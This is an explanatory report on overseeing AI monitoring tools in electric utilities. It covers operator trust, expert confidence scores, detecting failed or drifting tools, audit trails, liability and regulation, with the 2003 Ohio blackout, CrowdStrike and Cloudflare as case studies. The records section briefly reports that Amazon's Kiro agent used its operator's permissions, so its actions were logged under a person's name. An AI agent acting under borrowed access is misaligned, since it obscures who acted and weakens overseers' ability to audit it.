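Many designers expect people to review a tool's output better if the tool explains it. In about 52% of the articles covered by *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023), researchers tried to build appropriate trust by making the system more transparent. The review finds these methods promising but concludes that telling people about the system's uncertainty helps only sometimes.

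Explanations can raise trust without making decisions more accurate. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), participants looked for arousals, or brief disturbances of sleep, in recorded signals. Their trust in the AI averaged 7.3 without explanations and 8.8 with them, slightly above the 8.4 average for confidence in their own manual scoring. One participant reported that an explanation had "partially convinced" them to mark an arousal. An explanation can persuade people to accept the AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and trust ratings don't measure which has happened.

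People may also trust a tool less after it makes an error. *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021) gave participants wrong advice on the sixth of ten questions. Medical experts' average confidence was 78% on the first five questions, 56% on the sixth and 64% on the last four. The full group, which included people without medical training, showed no statistically significant drop. The experts' reaction is sensible if the tool is unreliable, but it could lead them to reject correct advice later.

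One method in the systematic review shows explanations only for predictions made with high confidence. This avoids giving people a persuasive argument for a doubtful answer, and the review reports that it brought their trust closer to the tool's actual reliability. However, the method depends on accurate confidence estimates, because a wrong prediction made with high confidence would still come with an explanation.

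These medical results apply only partly to control rooms. Unlike a sleep recording or skin image, the grid keeps changing while operators study it, and it responds to their actions. The finding that explanations can raise trust probably applies to operators too, but the size of the effect may differ. Results from casual users are even weaker evidence. *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-based Decision Support Systems* points out that people at work are experts in their fields and have to answer for their decisions.

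### PNNL's expert confidence scores

A confidence score shows an operator how certain a model is of its output, but the score may be high even when the output is wrong. PNNL therefore asked human experts to predict when a model would make mistakes. According to *Want Better AI?* (2023), a PNNL news release, the experts' scores predicted model behaviour that the model's own scores had missed, and in some analyses confidence scores were twice as accurate when a human provided them.

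The previous year's pilot study had weaker results. Fallon and colleagues used a classifier that separates generator trips from other frequency disturbances in phasor measurements from the eastern US grid. They put its reliability at 85%. Their expert, a power systems specialist who had trained control room staff, studied 62 events and was told whether the classifier had been right about each. He found that false positives often involved large spikes, distortion, or bumps in the middle of the recording.

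He then received 62 further events without this information and spent three hours rating, from 0 to 1, how likely the classifier was to be right about each. A researcher with no grid expertise did the same exercise. The team tested how well each person's scores predicted whether the classifier was right. In the table, a p-value is the probability of a relationship at least as strong as the one observed if the scores were unrelated to the classifier's performance.

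| Score | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Model's own | 0.002 |
| Expert's | 0.29 |
| Average of model and expert | Below 0.001 |
| Novice's | 0.55 |
| Average of model and novice | 0.002 |

The expert's scores alone did not significantly predict errors, and the estimated relationship ran in the wrong direction, with higher confidence associated with more errors. Averaging the expert's scores with the model's gave a stronger statistical result than the model's scores alone, while averaging in the novice's scores did not. This suggests that the expert contributed something useful, but a smaller p-value doesn't show how much better the predictions were. The test included only one expert and 14 classifier errors, and all the events came from the classifier's training data.

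The news release gives the same total of 124 events and 85% reliability, so its stronger claims may be based on the same data. For now, the pilot supports testing an expert's score alongside the model's, but not replacing one with the other.

### Ways to make review more effective

**Showing operators the underlying measurements**, such as voltages and flows, lets them judge the event itself instead of guessing whether the tool is right. GridOptions also lets operators compare several plans. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues argue that evidence for and against each option makes better use of human expertise than a single recommendation to accept or reject. The TenneT study didn't compare the two designs, so it didn't test this claim. Measurements are also a limited guide to the tool's reliability. In PNNL's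 pilot, the expert saw the recording of every event and still couldn't predict the classifier's errors.

If operators record their conclusion before the screen shows the tool's answer, the answer can't influence it. PNNL's questionnaire asked the expert to classify each event before rating the classifier, but the study had no group that worked in the reverse order. A company can run that comparison itself. If reviewers catch 75 of 100 planted errors when they judge first and 60 of 100 when they see the tool's answer first, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the order made no difference. Judging first takes extra time, so it suits a transformer warning that allows days for a decision better than an overload that allows minutes.

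**Requiring reasons for overruling** may discourage reviewers from doing so carelessly, but it also makes approval the easier choice. Suppose that in the earlier example it reduces wrongful overruling from 5% to 2% and the share of errors caught from 60% to 40%. Total errors fall from 605 to 374, but their cost rises from about €850,000 to €910,000 because reviewers find fewer missed incidents. Also asking for a short reason for a random sample of approvals would reduce this imbalance. Reasons also help developers. For example, PNNL's expert wrote that the classifier had been right on only 7 of 12 earlier events with harmonic distortion, which showed the researchers that he was basing his scores on very small counts.

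The most direct way for a company to measure whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant errors, because it then knows the right answers. Small tests give only rough estimates, though. If a reviewer catches 24 of 40 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 74%. Planted errors can also distort operators' trust in the tool. PNNL's expert used the share of errors in his practice set to estimate the classifier's overall reliability, so operators who see many planted errors may conclude that the tool is worse than it is. The company should tell them the real error rate. It should also run the tests on a simulator or on recorded events, where a planted recommendation can't lead to real switching.

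Operators can practise on recorded emergencies with the tool switched off, and the company can compare their speed and the limit violations they leave unresolved with their results from before they had the tool. If a task that used to take 8 minutes now takes 14, their skills may be fading. The simulation by Wickens and colleagues supports this concern but didn't test this remedy. Utilities may be able to run these exercises at outside facilities. For example, PNNL has a full control room simulator where it plans to let grid operators try new AI tools, according to the technology news site AZoM.

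The tool can also make it easier for operators to take over. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design for a grid assistant that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions, so the operator has time to study the situation before having to act.

### Responses too fast for human approval

Some responses have to happen faster than a person can read a recommendation. Yousu Chen, who leads a grid modelling programme at PNNL, says in the laboratory's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) that moving machine learning to local control makes "instant local decision-making" feasible. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed in less than half a minute, too fast for anyone to review a series of separate responses.

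Many grid decisions are much slower. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a program first trained to control a grid by itself and then adapted to propose switching plans for an operator to confirm. It produces a recommendation in under three seconds, which leaves nearly all the available time for human review. According to the study, operators also anticipate most congestion and deal with it in advance. For these decisions, the need for speed justifies faster analysis but does not justify removing the operator's approval.

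When there is no time for human review, people can approve the limits of an automatic response beforehand, as engineers do when they set protective relays. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) accepts autonomous operation for routine tasks and for instantaneous physical stabilisation. It argues that greater autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. It also argues that people should keep authority over high-consequence decisions.

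A company could allow a battery controller to inject up to 20 MW for up to ten minutes when the frequency falls below a set value. A simple program outside the learned model would enforce both limits, and the operator could switch the function off at any time. A larger or longer injection would need approval. An operator can't interrupt an action that takes half a second, so people control such an action mainly by choosing the limits and deciding when the function may run.

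Approval in advance can still fail if the people who set the limits consider each device separately, because one automatic response can trigger others, as in the Iberian blackout. A company therefore has to simulate many devices responding at once before it approves their limits. It also has to check that the installed equipment uses the approved settings.

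## Detecting when the monitoring tool has degraded or failed

A monitoring tool that raises no alerts may have found nothing wrong or may have stopped working, and the screen can look the same either way. Staff who can't tell the difference may be worse off than staff with no tool, because they treat the lack of alerts as evidence that the grid is healthy.

The less often a monitoring tool normally raises alerts, the longer it must be silent before the silence suggests a failure. If a working tool's alerts arrive independently at an average of four a week, the chance of a week without any is about 2%. If they average one a month, the chance of three months without any is about 5%, so a failed tool could go unnoticed for that long. A company therefore needs ways to check the tool without waiting for the next alert.

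### The alarms that stopped in Ohio

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, where three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and failed. The utility's alarm software had stopped about 50 minutes before it lost the first of these lines. The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, gives this sequence:

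| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm reaches the control room |
| 14:27 | A line trips and reconnects, but operators get no alarm or log entry |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephones about that line |
| 14:41 | The main server for the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails |
| 15:05 | The first of the three lines goes out of service |
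| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | The second line goes out of service |
| 15:41 | The third line goes out of service |
| 15:42 | An operator tells IT staff that the alarms are not working |

IT staff learned of the alarm failure 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. The alarm process had stalled while handling a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the buffers overflowed. The backup server took over the software in its stalled state, so it failed after 13 minutes.

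GE Energy, which supplied the software, later explained the stall in The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Two processes could write to the same data structure at once (a race condition), and the resulting corruption sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The fault could occur only within a few milliseconds, and engineers took about eight weeks to find it. GE's manager doubted that more testing would have revealed it, since the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering it. GE had an interest in making this claim, but the long search makes it believable.

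The rest of the control system still collected valid measurements and sent them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the same measurements manually if they had known that the alarms had failed. Signs of the failure included flat lines on some chart recorders and screens that took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The failing servers paged the IT staff automatically, but the IT staff didn't tell the operators. After the restart at 15:08, diagnostics showed every expected process running, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving.

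NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) excludes the alarm processor's failure from its list of causes and blames the decisions of the organisations involved. The evidence supports this view. FirstEnergy told investigators that the alarm software had failed before, yet the company had no system to notify operators when it failed.

### Monitoring the alarm system

NERC's standards now require such a notification. *TOP-010-1(i)* obliges transmission operators and balancing authorities, which match generation to demand, to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their operators when the alarm processor fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of reliability coordinators, which oversee wider areas. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* list, which has entries from 2026, still includes IRO-018-1(i). This is only indirect evidence of what applies elsewhere,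 so a company should check NERC's own list for the versions in force.

According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), the monitor can run inside the main monitoring system, provided that a stalled alarm processor does not also stop the monitor. The document gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. In a typical heartbeat design, the alarm software sends a short signal every few seconds, and another program warns the operators if the signal stops.

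A heartbeat can still miss a failure like FirstEnergy's, in which the process was running but producing nothing. An end-to-end test is stronger. Every five minutes, a small program could change the status of a dummy breaker in the SCADA data and check that an alarm appears on the operators' screen within ten seconds. If it didn't, the program would sound a buzzer in the control room over a separate connection. Operators would then learn of an alarm failure within just over five minutes.

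The two standards deal with the alarm processor, so they may not cover a machine learning detector that runs beside it. They also don't name distribution companies. A company can still apply the same principle. Each morning, it might feed the detector a stored recording of a known fault, labelled as a dummy circuit, and check that the detector produces the usual score and a test alert. A missing alert means the path is broken, and a different score means someone has changed the model or the software that prepares its data. The company should also count the results, because a tool that receives data on 10,000 circuits and returns 9,400 scores has skipped 600 without raising an alert.

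### Sources of drift

A stored recording never changes, so a tool can pass that test every morning while it gets steadily worse on live data. The usual reason is drift, a change in the data or the monitored system that makes a trained model less accurate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) attributes drift to data that the original training set did not represent. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote this guidance on using AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes.

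| Source of drift | Example | Likely effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New equipment | Replacement meters record smaller voltage spikes than the old ones did | Healthy circuits look worse |
| Rewired circuits | A crew moves 200 customers to another transformer, but the network map still shows the old one | The model compares meters with the wrong neighbours |
| Changed reporting habits | A plant asks staff to report every minor drip | "Leak" no longer suggests a serious problem |
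| Supplier updates | New software sends zero for a missing reading where it used to send a blank | The model treats gaps as power cuts |
| New kinds of load | A data centre connects to a line that used to supply houses and shops | Normal demand no longer resembles the training data |

Data centres are the most pressing current example. NERC found that for about 77% of the operating data-centre load it evaluated, models could not predict the response to a disturbance. When the voltage dips, a data centre may automatically switch to its backup supply, and the timing depends on settings the utility may not know. If a 300 MW site does this during a brief short circuit several miles away, the grid loses 300 MW of demand at once, and a classifier trained before the site existed may report a failed line.

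NERC's figure concerns models of how load behaves, but it also undermines training fault detectors on simulated faults. If the simulation misrepresents the largest customers, the detector will learn from events that unfold differently on the real grid. The figure doesn't show that 77% of fault detectors would fail.

### Finding drift before it causes a missed incident

Checks on the input data give the earliest warning because they can run before anyone knows which alerts were right. Software compares each week's data with the training data on the share of missing readings, the average and spread of each measurement, and the number of values outside the training range. The comparison should use training data from the same season, so that normal seasonal changes aren't mistaken for drift.

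The limits should also reflect the size of a change, not just its statistical significance. With a million voltage readings and a standard deviation of 3 volts, the standard error of the average is about 0.003 volts. A shift of 0.02 volts would then be nearly seven standard errors, which is statistically significant but makes no practical difference. A rise in missing readings from 2% to 9% deserves attention however many readings there are.

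Inputs can stay the same while their meaning changes. If a company replaces one type of cable joint with another, the same pattern of voltage spikes may no longer precede a failure. Only results from the field will reveal this. Suppose that crews normally confirm 95% of a tool's alerts, and that they confirm 42 of the latest 50. The expected number is 50 × 0.95 = 47.5, and the standard deviation is

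√(50 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 1.54

The result is 5.5 below the expected number, or about 3.6 standard deviations. The exact binomial calculation shows that a result that low would occur about once in 310 samples. The normal curve gives about one in 5,600, but it is a poor approximation when the expected number of failures is only 2.5. A company that checked 50 alerts a week and investigated at 42 or fewer would start a needless investigation about once every six years, which is acceptable.

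The same rule is slow to detect smaller declines. If the true confirmation rate fell to 90%, a sample of 50 would trigger an investigation only about 12% of the time. Adding up results over eight weeks makes such a decline much easier to detect. A total of 360 confirmations in 400 alerts would be 20 below the expected 380, or 4.6 standard deviations.

A low count shows that something has changed, but the tool may not be at fault. Crews may have started arriving later, after intermittent faults have cleared, or a new supervisor may want stronger evidence before recording a fault as confirmed. Engineers should check what the eight unconfirmed alerts have in common. If six came from circuits with the new meters, they should examine the meters first.

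The confirmation rate can also stay at 95% after the tool has stopped detecting one kind of fault. Random inspections of unflagged circuits are a poor way to discover this when faults are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 circuits, the tool misses one fault a day at the medium threshold. A crew that inspected 100 unflagged circuits a week would find a missed fault about once in two years.

Checking whether the tool warned of each past outage is far more efficient than random inspection, and it would give Enedis a recall figure for CartoLine. Suppose the tool had raised an alert in time for 16 of 20 outages caused by slow faults last year and only 9 of 20 this year. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 20, which is enough to justify a closer look. Random inspections are still worth some effort because they can find faults that have not yet caused an outage.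 The company can concentrate them on scores just below the threshold and on recently changed circuits, as long as it doesn't treat those results as typical of the whole network.

### How retraining can entrench errors

The natural response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. CISA recommends continuously updating models with new operational data to improve precision and reduce errors. Retraining works only if the new labels are correct, and a tool that is used to direct crews also influences which faults they find.

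Suppose a network has 100 developing faults, of which 80 are damaged joints and 20 are wet cables. The tool finds 72 of the joints but only 2 of the cables. Crews visit only flagged circuits, and the database records every other circuit as healthy. If engineers retrain the tool on these records, 18 of the 20 wet cables will be labelled healthy, and the new model may miss wet cables completely.

The company's figures would probably not show this. If the new model finds the same 72 joints and no cables, its true recall is 72%, but its apparent recall is 97% because the company's records contain only 74 faults. The error persists until cables fail and someone corrects their labels. EPRI's advice to keep automated labels out of training data for incident reports applies here too. Circuits that nobody inspected should count as unknown, and engineers should test each new model on cases labelled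 independently of the tool, through inspections or failures.

A model of normal behaviour, which is trained without labels, can fail in a similar way. Suppose a slow fault raises a transformer's temperature by half a degree a month, and engineers retrain an autoencoder every month on the latest data. The temperatures each version checks are only slightly higher than those it was trained on, so after two years the transformer is 12 degrees hotter and no version has raised an alert. Comparing the newest model with one from two years earlier would reveal the change.

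### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A monitoring tool can also damage the systems it monitors. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, the company sent a routine update to the patterns its software uses to recognise attacks. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems began restarting repeatedly.

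CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch the company introduced in February. A definition file listed 21 input fields for a new type of pattern, but the software supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every early pattern, including those in the 12 automated test cases, accepted any value in the 21st field. When one of the July patterns required a specific value there, the software tried to read a 21st value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. A separate checking program had approved the update because it was also written for 21 inputs.

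CrowdStrike's update was a data file, not new program code, and the company sent it out without the staged release it has since added. The patterns in the update were handwritten rules, which CrowdStrike stresses were separate from its machine learning models. But a machine learning detector often receives its thresholds and input definitions through the same kind of rapid update.

A computer that keeps restarting may not stay up long enough to download a correction, so someone may have to repair each machine in person. By 29 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows installations online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. The company corrected the number of inputs, prevented the software from reading past the end of its data, and added tests with a specific value in every field. It now releases these updates in stages and lets customers choose where and when to install them.

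### Cloudflare's outage of November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and blocks attacks on them. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes so that the model can respond to new kinds of bots.

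Cloudflare (2025) published its own account of the 18 November failure. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the model's feature file then began to return duplicate rows because it did not exclude a second set of tables. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file exceeded the software's limit of 200. Cloudflare's system distributed the file to the whole network. On machines with the newer traffic software, the program crashed and visitors saw error pages.

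Machines with the older software kept passing traffic but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. A check for crashes would have caught the first failure but not this one, which a check for sudden runs of identical scores would have detected.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but diagnosis took about two hours. The permission change had reached only part of the database, so each new file could be good or bad depending on where the query ran. The network recovered and failed repeatedly, which is unusual for an internal error, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time, which strengthened the suspicion. Cloudflare's debugging software also used so much processing power on the errors that it slowed responses.

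At 13:05 engineers routed two affected services around the failing software, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and had an earlier, correct version running across the network by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as user input and to add more switches that can turn off a feature everywhere.

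A simple check before distribution, such as refusing any file with more than 200 features and keeping the previous one, would probably have prevented the Cloudflare outage, which involved neither model drift nor an attack. Cloudflare needs to update the file quickly because bots often change tactics, but testing it on one machine could take seconds.

### False or manipulated input

Cloudflare's team wrongly suspected an attack, but a team could also miss a real one. CISA warns that attackers can manipulate a tool's data, model or software to produce wrong results or get around safety measures. A sudden change in scores may therefore come from drift, a broken sensor or deliberate interference, and the tool's output will rarely show which.

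CISA's guidance recommends comparing the AI system's output with other sources, such as separate temperature or voltage sensors or an employee's observation of the equipment. These sources help only if an intruder can't alter them too. CISA also advises companies to log inputs and outputs, to define a "known good state" that they can restore from backup, and to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. The advice is voluntary, and several security vendors contributed to it, but these measures don't require buying a vendor's product.

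### Falling back to other methods

CISA tells companies to set thresholds for returning to systems without AI, and to cover in their incident procedures how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should agree on the thresholds and procedures before a failure, when nobody is under pressure to keep the tool running. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Sign of trouble | First response |
| --- | --- |
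| Two test alerts in a row fail to arrive | Tell the operators at once and start the manual procedure |
| More than 5% of readings are missing or frozen | Ignore the tool's scores for the affected circuits and rely on fixed limits |
| Crews confirm 42 or fewer of 50 alerts | Keep the tool running, but compare each alert with a second source until engineers find the reason |
| Someone may have altered the input | Disconnect the tool from any control function and check independent sensors |

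Independent alarms must keep working when a fault disables the main ones. FirstEnergy's backup server ran the same stalled software, and Cloudflare's older traffic software read the same bad file. A fixed voltage limit in a substation relay, with its own sensor and its own link to the control room, would still work in either kind of failure. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force proposed giving control rooms map displays whose data bypass the main control system.

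A manual procedure also has to be fast enough. If an operator needs 20 seconds to check each of 300 substation displays, a full round takes 100 minutes. In Ohio, the second and third lines failed less than ten minutes apart. The procedure should therefore start with perhaps the 30 most important line flows, which one person can check in ten minutes. It should also tell operators to call neighbouring companies, which still had good data in 2003, and to believe them unless a direct measurement shows otherwise. A timed drill will show whether the procedure works with normal night-shift staffing.

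With staged updates, a faulty file reaches only a few machines before someone notices. A utility with 300 monitored servers might update 3 and wait an hour, then update 30 and wait a day before updating the rest. The first group should include each main type of machine but never both a server and its backup. The utility also has to ask whether a supplier's data files follow this schedule, since CrowdStrike's update was a data file. The stages may be shorter for urgent security updates, but even ten minutes on three machines would expose an immediate crash.

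To restore the previous version, engineers need the old model and its thresholds, feature list and data-preparation software, because an old model can fail on data in a new format. They also need to know how long the restoration takes. FirstEnergy's staff considered fully restarting the control system after 15:42 but decided against it, partly because they didn't know how long the system would be unavailable. Once the old version is running, someone should send a test alert through it and ask the operators whether the alert arrived.

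## Records, responsibility and regulation

After staff restore a failed tool, someone still has to establish what went wrong and who is responsible. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why. This is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with EPRI's finding that none of the utilities it studied monitored their report classifiers as they would other core software.

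An audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct what a tool received, what it produced and what people did with its output. The audit trail for a monitoring tool needs seven kinds of record.

| Record | What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input data | The readings as the model received them, with gaps and arrival times | The archive holds corrected readings, so nobody can repeat the calculation |
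| Model and software version | The model file, the data-preparation software, and who approved each change | Engineers test today's model instead of the one that ran that day |
| Threshold | The value in force and the reason for choosing it | Nobody can tell why a score did or did not lead to an alert |
| Output | Every score, including those below the threshold | A missed alert leaves no trace |
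| What the operator saw | The contents of the screen, and which displays the operator opened | Investigators assume that the operator saw a warning on another page |
| Action | What staff did, when, and why | A dismissed alert looks like one that nobody opened |
| Outcome | The repair report, laboratory result or outage record, linked to the score | The company never learns whether the tool was right |

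Limited storage is rarely a good reason to keep fewer records. If a model uses 50 numbers for each of 10,000 circuits, a year of daily inputs takes up about 1.5 gigabytes. Phasor data are bulkier, and a unit that sends 20 values 30 times a second produces about 76 gigabytes a year. A company with hundreds of units may therefore keep the full stream for a few months and then only the minutes around known incidents, which means it loses the data for any incident it discovers after that.

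Language models need fuller records than other models because engineers may not get the same answer by running one again. Dvorackova (2026) writes in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI systems are hard to reproduce because their models vary from run to run and because the systems depend on data, configurations and policies. A supplier may also withdraw the model. A company that uses a chatbot such as Orca should therefore save the question, the passages the software retrieved and the exact answer.

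The records should also show whether a person or a program acted. If a repair agent uses an engineer's account, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly used its operator's permissions, the log will list the agent's commands under the engineer's name. Utility Dive reports on a 2026 survey of organisations in 60 industries by the security firm Netwrix, which sells software for managing accounts. Three-quarters of the organisations did not fully oversee what AI accounts did in their systems, although 41% let AI agents handle sensitive data and vital tasks.

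### Reconstructing one missed alert

Suppose a distribution company has a tool that gives each circuit a score from 0 to 1 every morning, based on the voltage events that its smart meters recorded over the previous week. On 12 March a cable joint fails and 1,800 customers lose power for five hours. The tool had raised no alert. The company's records contain these entries:

| Date | Entry |
| --- | --- |
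| 2 March | The supplier installs version 3.2, which leaves out meters that report late. Version 3.1 waited for them |
| 4 March | The maintenance manager raises the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 because crews have a backlog |
| 9 March | The circuit scores 0.66, with data from only 48 of its 60 meters |
| 10 March | The circuit scores 0.68. The planner opens the alert list, which does not include it |
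| 12 March | The joint fails |

The engineers first run version 3.2 on the data it received on 9 March and get 0.66 again. A different score would mean that part of the record was missing or wrong. They then run version 3.1 with all 60 meters and get 0.74.

| Test on the data for 9 March | Score | Alert at 0.60? | Alert at 0.70? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 3.2, 48 meters | 0.66 | Yes | No |
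| Version 3.1, 60 meters | 0.74 | Yes | Yes |

With either the old threshold or the old version, the system would have produced an alert three days before the failure. If crews can usually inspect and repair a joint within two days, the company could probably have prevented the outage. The supplier can therefore blame the new threshold, and the company can blame the update.

Now suppose the company had kept only its alerts. It would have no entry for the circuit, so the engineers would run the current version of the tool on the archived readings, which now include those that arrived late. They would get 0.74, which is above the current threshold, and wrongly conclude that the tool had raised an alert and that the planner, the only person who had made no mistake, had ignored it.

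In Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026), Christian Debes, head of data analytics and AI at the firm SPRYFOX, describes how his team investigates a model's confident mistakes. The team asks, in order, whether the problem arose in training or in use, whether similar inputs produce the same error, and whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. It waits until after these questions to use methods that estimate how much each input contributed to the result. According to Debes, most teams just log the error, perhaps add it to a test set, and move on.

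The engineers can investigate the missed alert in the same order. The problem arose in use, because the model received incomplete data. The engineers would next look for other circuits with late meters. If they find 300, the company has 300 unreliable scores every morning, and correcting those is more urgent than explaining the one outage. They would also count how many circuits with scores between 0.60 and 0.70 have failed, to estimate how many failures the higher threshold would miss.

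Staff who run the tool should not be able to alter these records, because they may have a motive to do so. The company can send each day's entries to a store where those staff can add data but not change or delete it. As with telemetry, all the clocks must be synchronized.

### Dividing responsibility

Four parties usually share responsibility for a monitoring tool. The supplier should describe the tool's limits accurately and explain every change to it. The model owner, a named employee of the utility, should test each version on local data and watch for drift. The operator or planner should respond to what the screen shows. Management should decide what the tool may do, provide enough staff to act on its output, and accept or reject the remaining risk.

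In the example, the supplier is at fault if it did not disclose that version 3.2 leaves out late meters. If it did disclose this, the model owner should have tested the effect before accepting the update. The manager's decision should be judged by what the manager knew. The model owner may have estimated that the higher threshold would save 15 visits a week and miss four more faults a year. In that case, this outage is one of the four expected misses, and the company should debate whether the trade-off was sensible rather than look for someone who broke a rule. If nobody made an estimate, the manager accepted a risk of unknown size.

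A planner is not responsible for failing to act on an alert that never appeared. A company also should not assume that an operator who approves a tool's output takes on responsibility for it, because reviewers miss many of a tool's errors even when they look for them.

Companies often promise that people will remain accountable but don't say who. The chief financial officer of Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, told journalists in September 2026 that the utility would not automate accountability or risk management. Utility Dive reports that the utility declined to detail which processes it plans to hand to agentic AI. Outsiders can't assess such a promise without a list of decisions and the person responsible for each.

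### What the law leaves open

A company's internal division of responsibility does not determine who pays for damage. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector*, an article about US power generators, describes three possible claims. An injured party could sue the supplier over a defective algorithm, or the generator for negligence in supervising, testing or validating the tool. If AI controls a safety-critical system, the injured party could also argue for strict liability, which applies to abnormally dangerous activities and does not require proof of negligence.

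Negligence law is hard to apply when nobody can explain why the model failed. A court would have to decide how much testing a careful company does, and the industry has no settled practice to use as a standard. Common test protocols, such as those planned under SAFERai.power, could eventually provide that standard. Good records would help a company prove it was careful, but they would also be evidence against a careless company, so some companies have a reason to keep few records.

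Mondaq warns that standard liability and property insurance may exclude losses connected with AI or cyber incidents. A utility can ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an outage that a wrong model output helped to cause.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It protects only individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of data, so a utility that wants to recover its own repair costs from a supplier must rely mainly on its contract. That contract should specify who pays when an update causes a missed fault. The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability but withdrew them in 2025.

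Mondaq treats it as an open question whether companies face the same enforcement for reliability violations caused by AI-driven decisions as for those caused by human decisions. The standards suggest that they do, because they place duties on the company and make no exception for software. When NERC sets a penalty, it considers whether the company reported itself, cooperated, had a compliance programme and tried to conceal anything. Complete records are directly relevant to several of these factors.

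### New York's inventory of AI systems

Regulators can't check records for tools they don't know about. On 17 September 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission voted to make the state's utilities report on their use of AI twice a year. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, officials called this one of the first efforts of its kind in the nation, and the first reports are due within 60 days, or by 16 November if counted from the vote.

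*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the order covers gas, water and electric utilities. Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and disclose its policies, procedures and protocols. The commission will judge these against commonly accepted governance frameworks and use what it learns to decide whether it needs new regulations. National Grid told WXXI News that it would provide the inventory.

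The commissioners' reasons include invented output, bias, privacy, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". They also admit a more basic problem in the order, quoted by Utility Dive, which is that "the actual extent and scope" of AI in New York's utilities "remains unclear".

The inventory's value will depend on how utilities interpret the order's definition of an AI system. The order defines it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people have set. Read literally, this could include a smart meter that disconnects a customer at 270 volts, even though an engineer wrote that rule. If one utility lists 20 learned models and another lists 200 programs of every kind, the second does not necessarily use more AI.

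Published accounts of the order mention inventories and policies but not performance. A utility could therefore describe a detector fully without revealing that it misses half of all faults. The commission would learn more if it also asked for each tool's role, its recall on recent incidents, and the date of its last test.

New York acted while other states were only beginning to examine AI in utility operations. Mondaq reports that by August 2026 no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on the subject, and only Arizona's had opened an examination. It asked electric, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October.

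In Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman have asked the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority (PURA) for a similar review. In an article of 14 October for the legal news service Law360, Keller (2026) reports that their petition covers electric, gas and water systems and cites statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI.

The petition goes into more detail than the published descriptions of New York's order. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* reports that the petition seeks details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols for its use and the role of outside vendors. It asks about customer systems, metering and power plant maintenance. Tong argues that companies are adopting AI faster than officials can understand and control the risks. The petition cannot oblige utilities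 to report without a decision by PURA, and neither WSHU nor Keller reports one.

### The EU AI Act's category for electricity

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including those intended as safety components in the supply of electricity or in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. Such infrastructure includes services such as cloud computing, data centres and public telecommunications networks. A utility's dependence on its billing server is not enough to put the server in this category.

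The Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding, adds that such components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the safety of people and property, but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure, and excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

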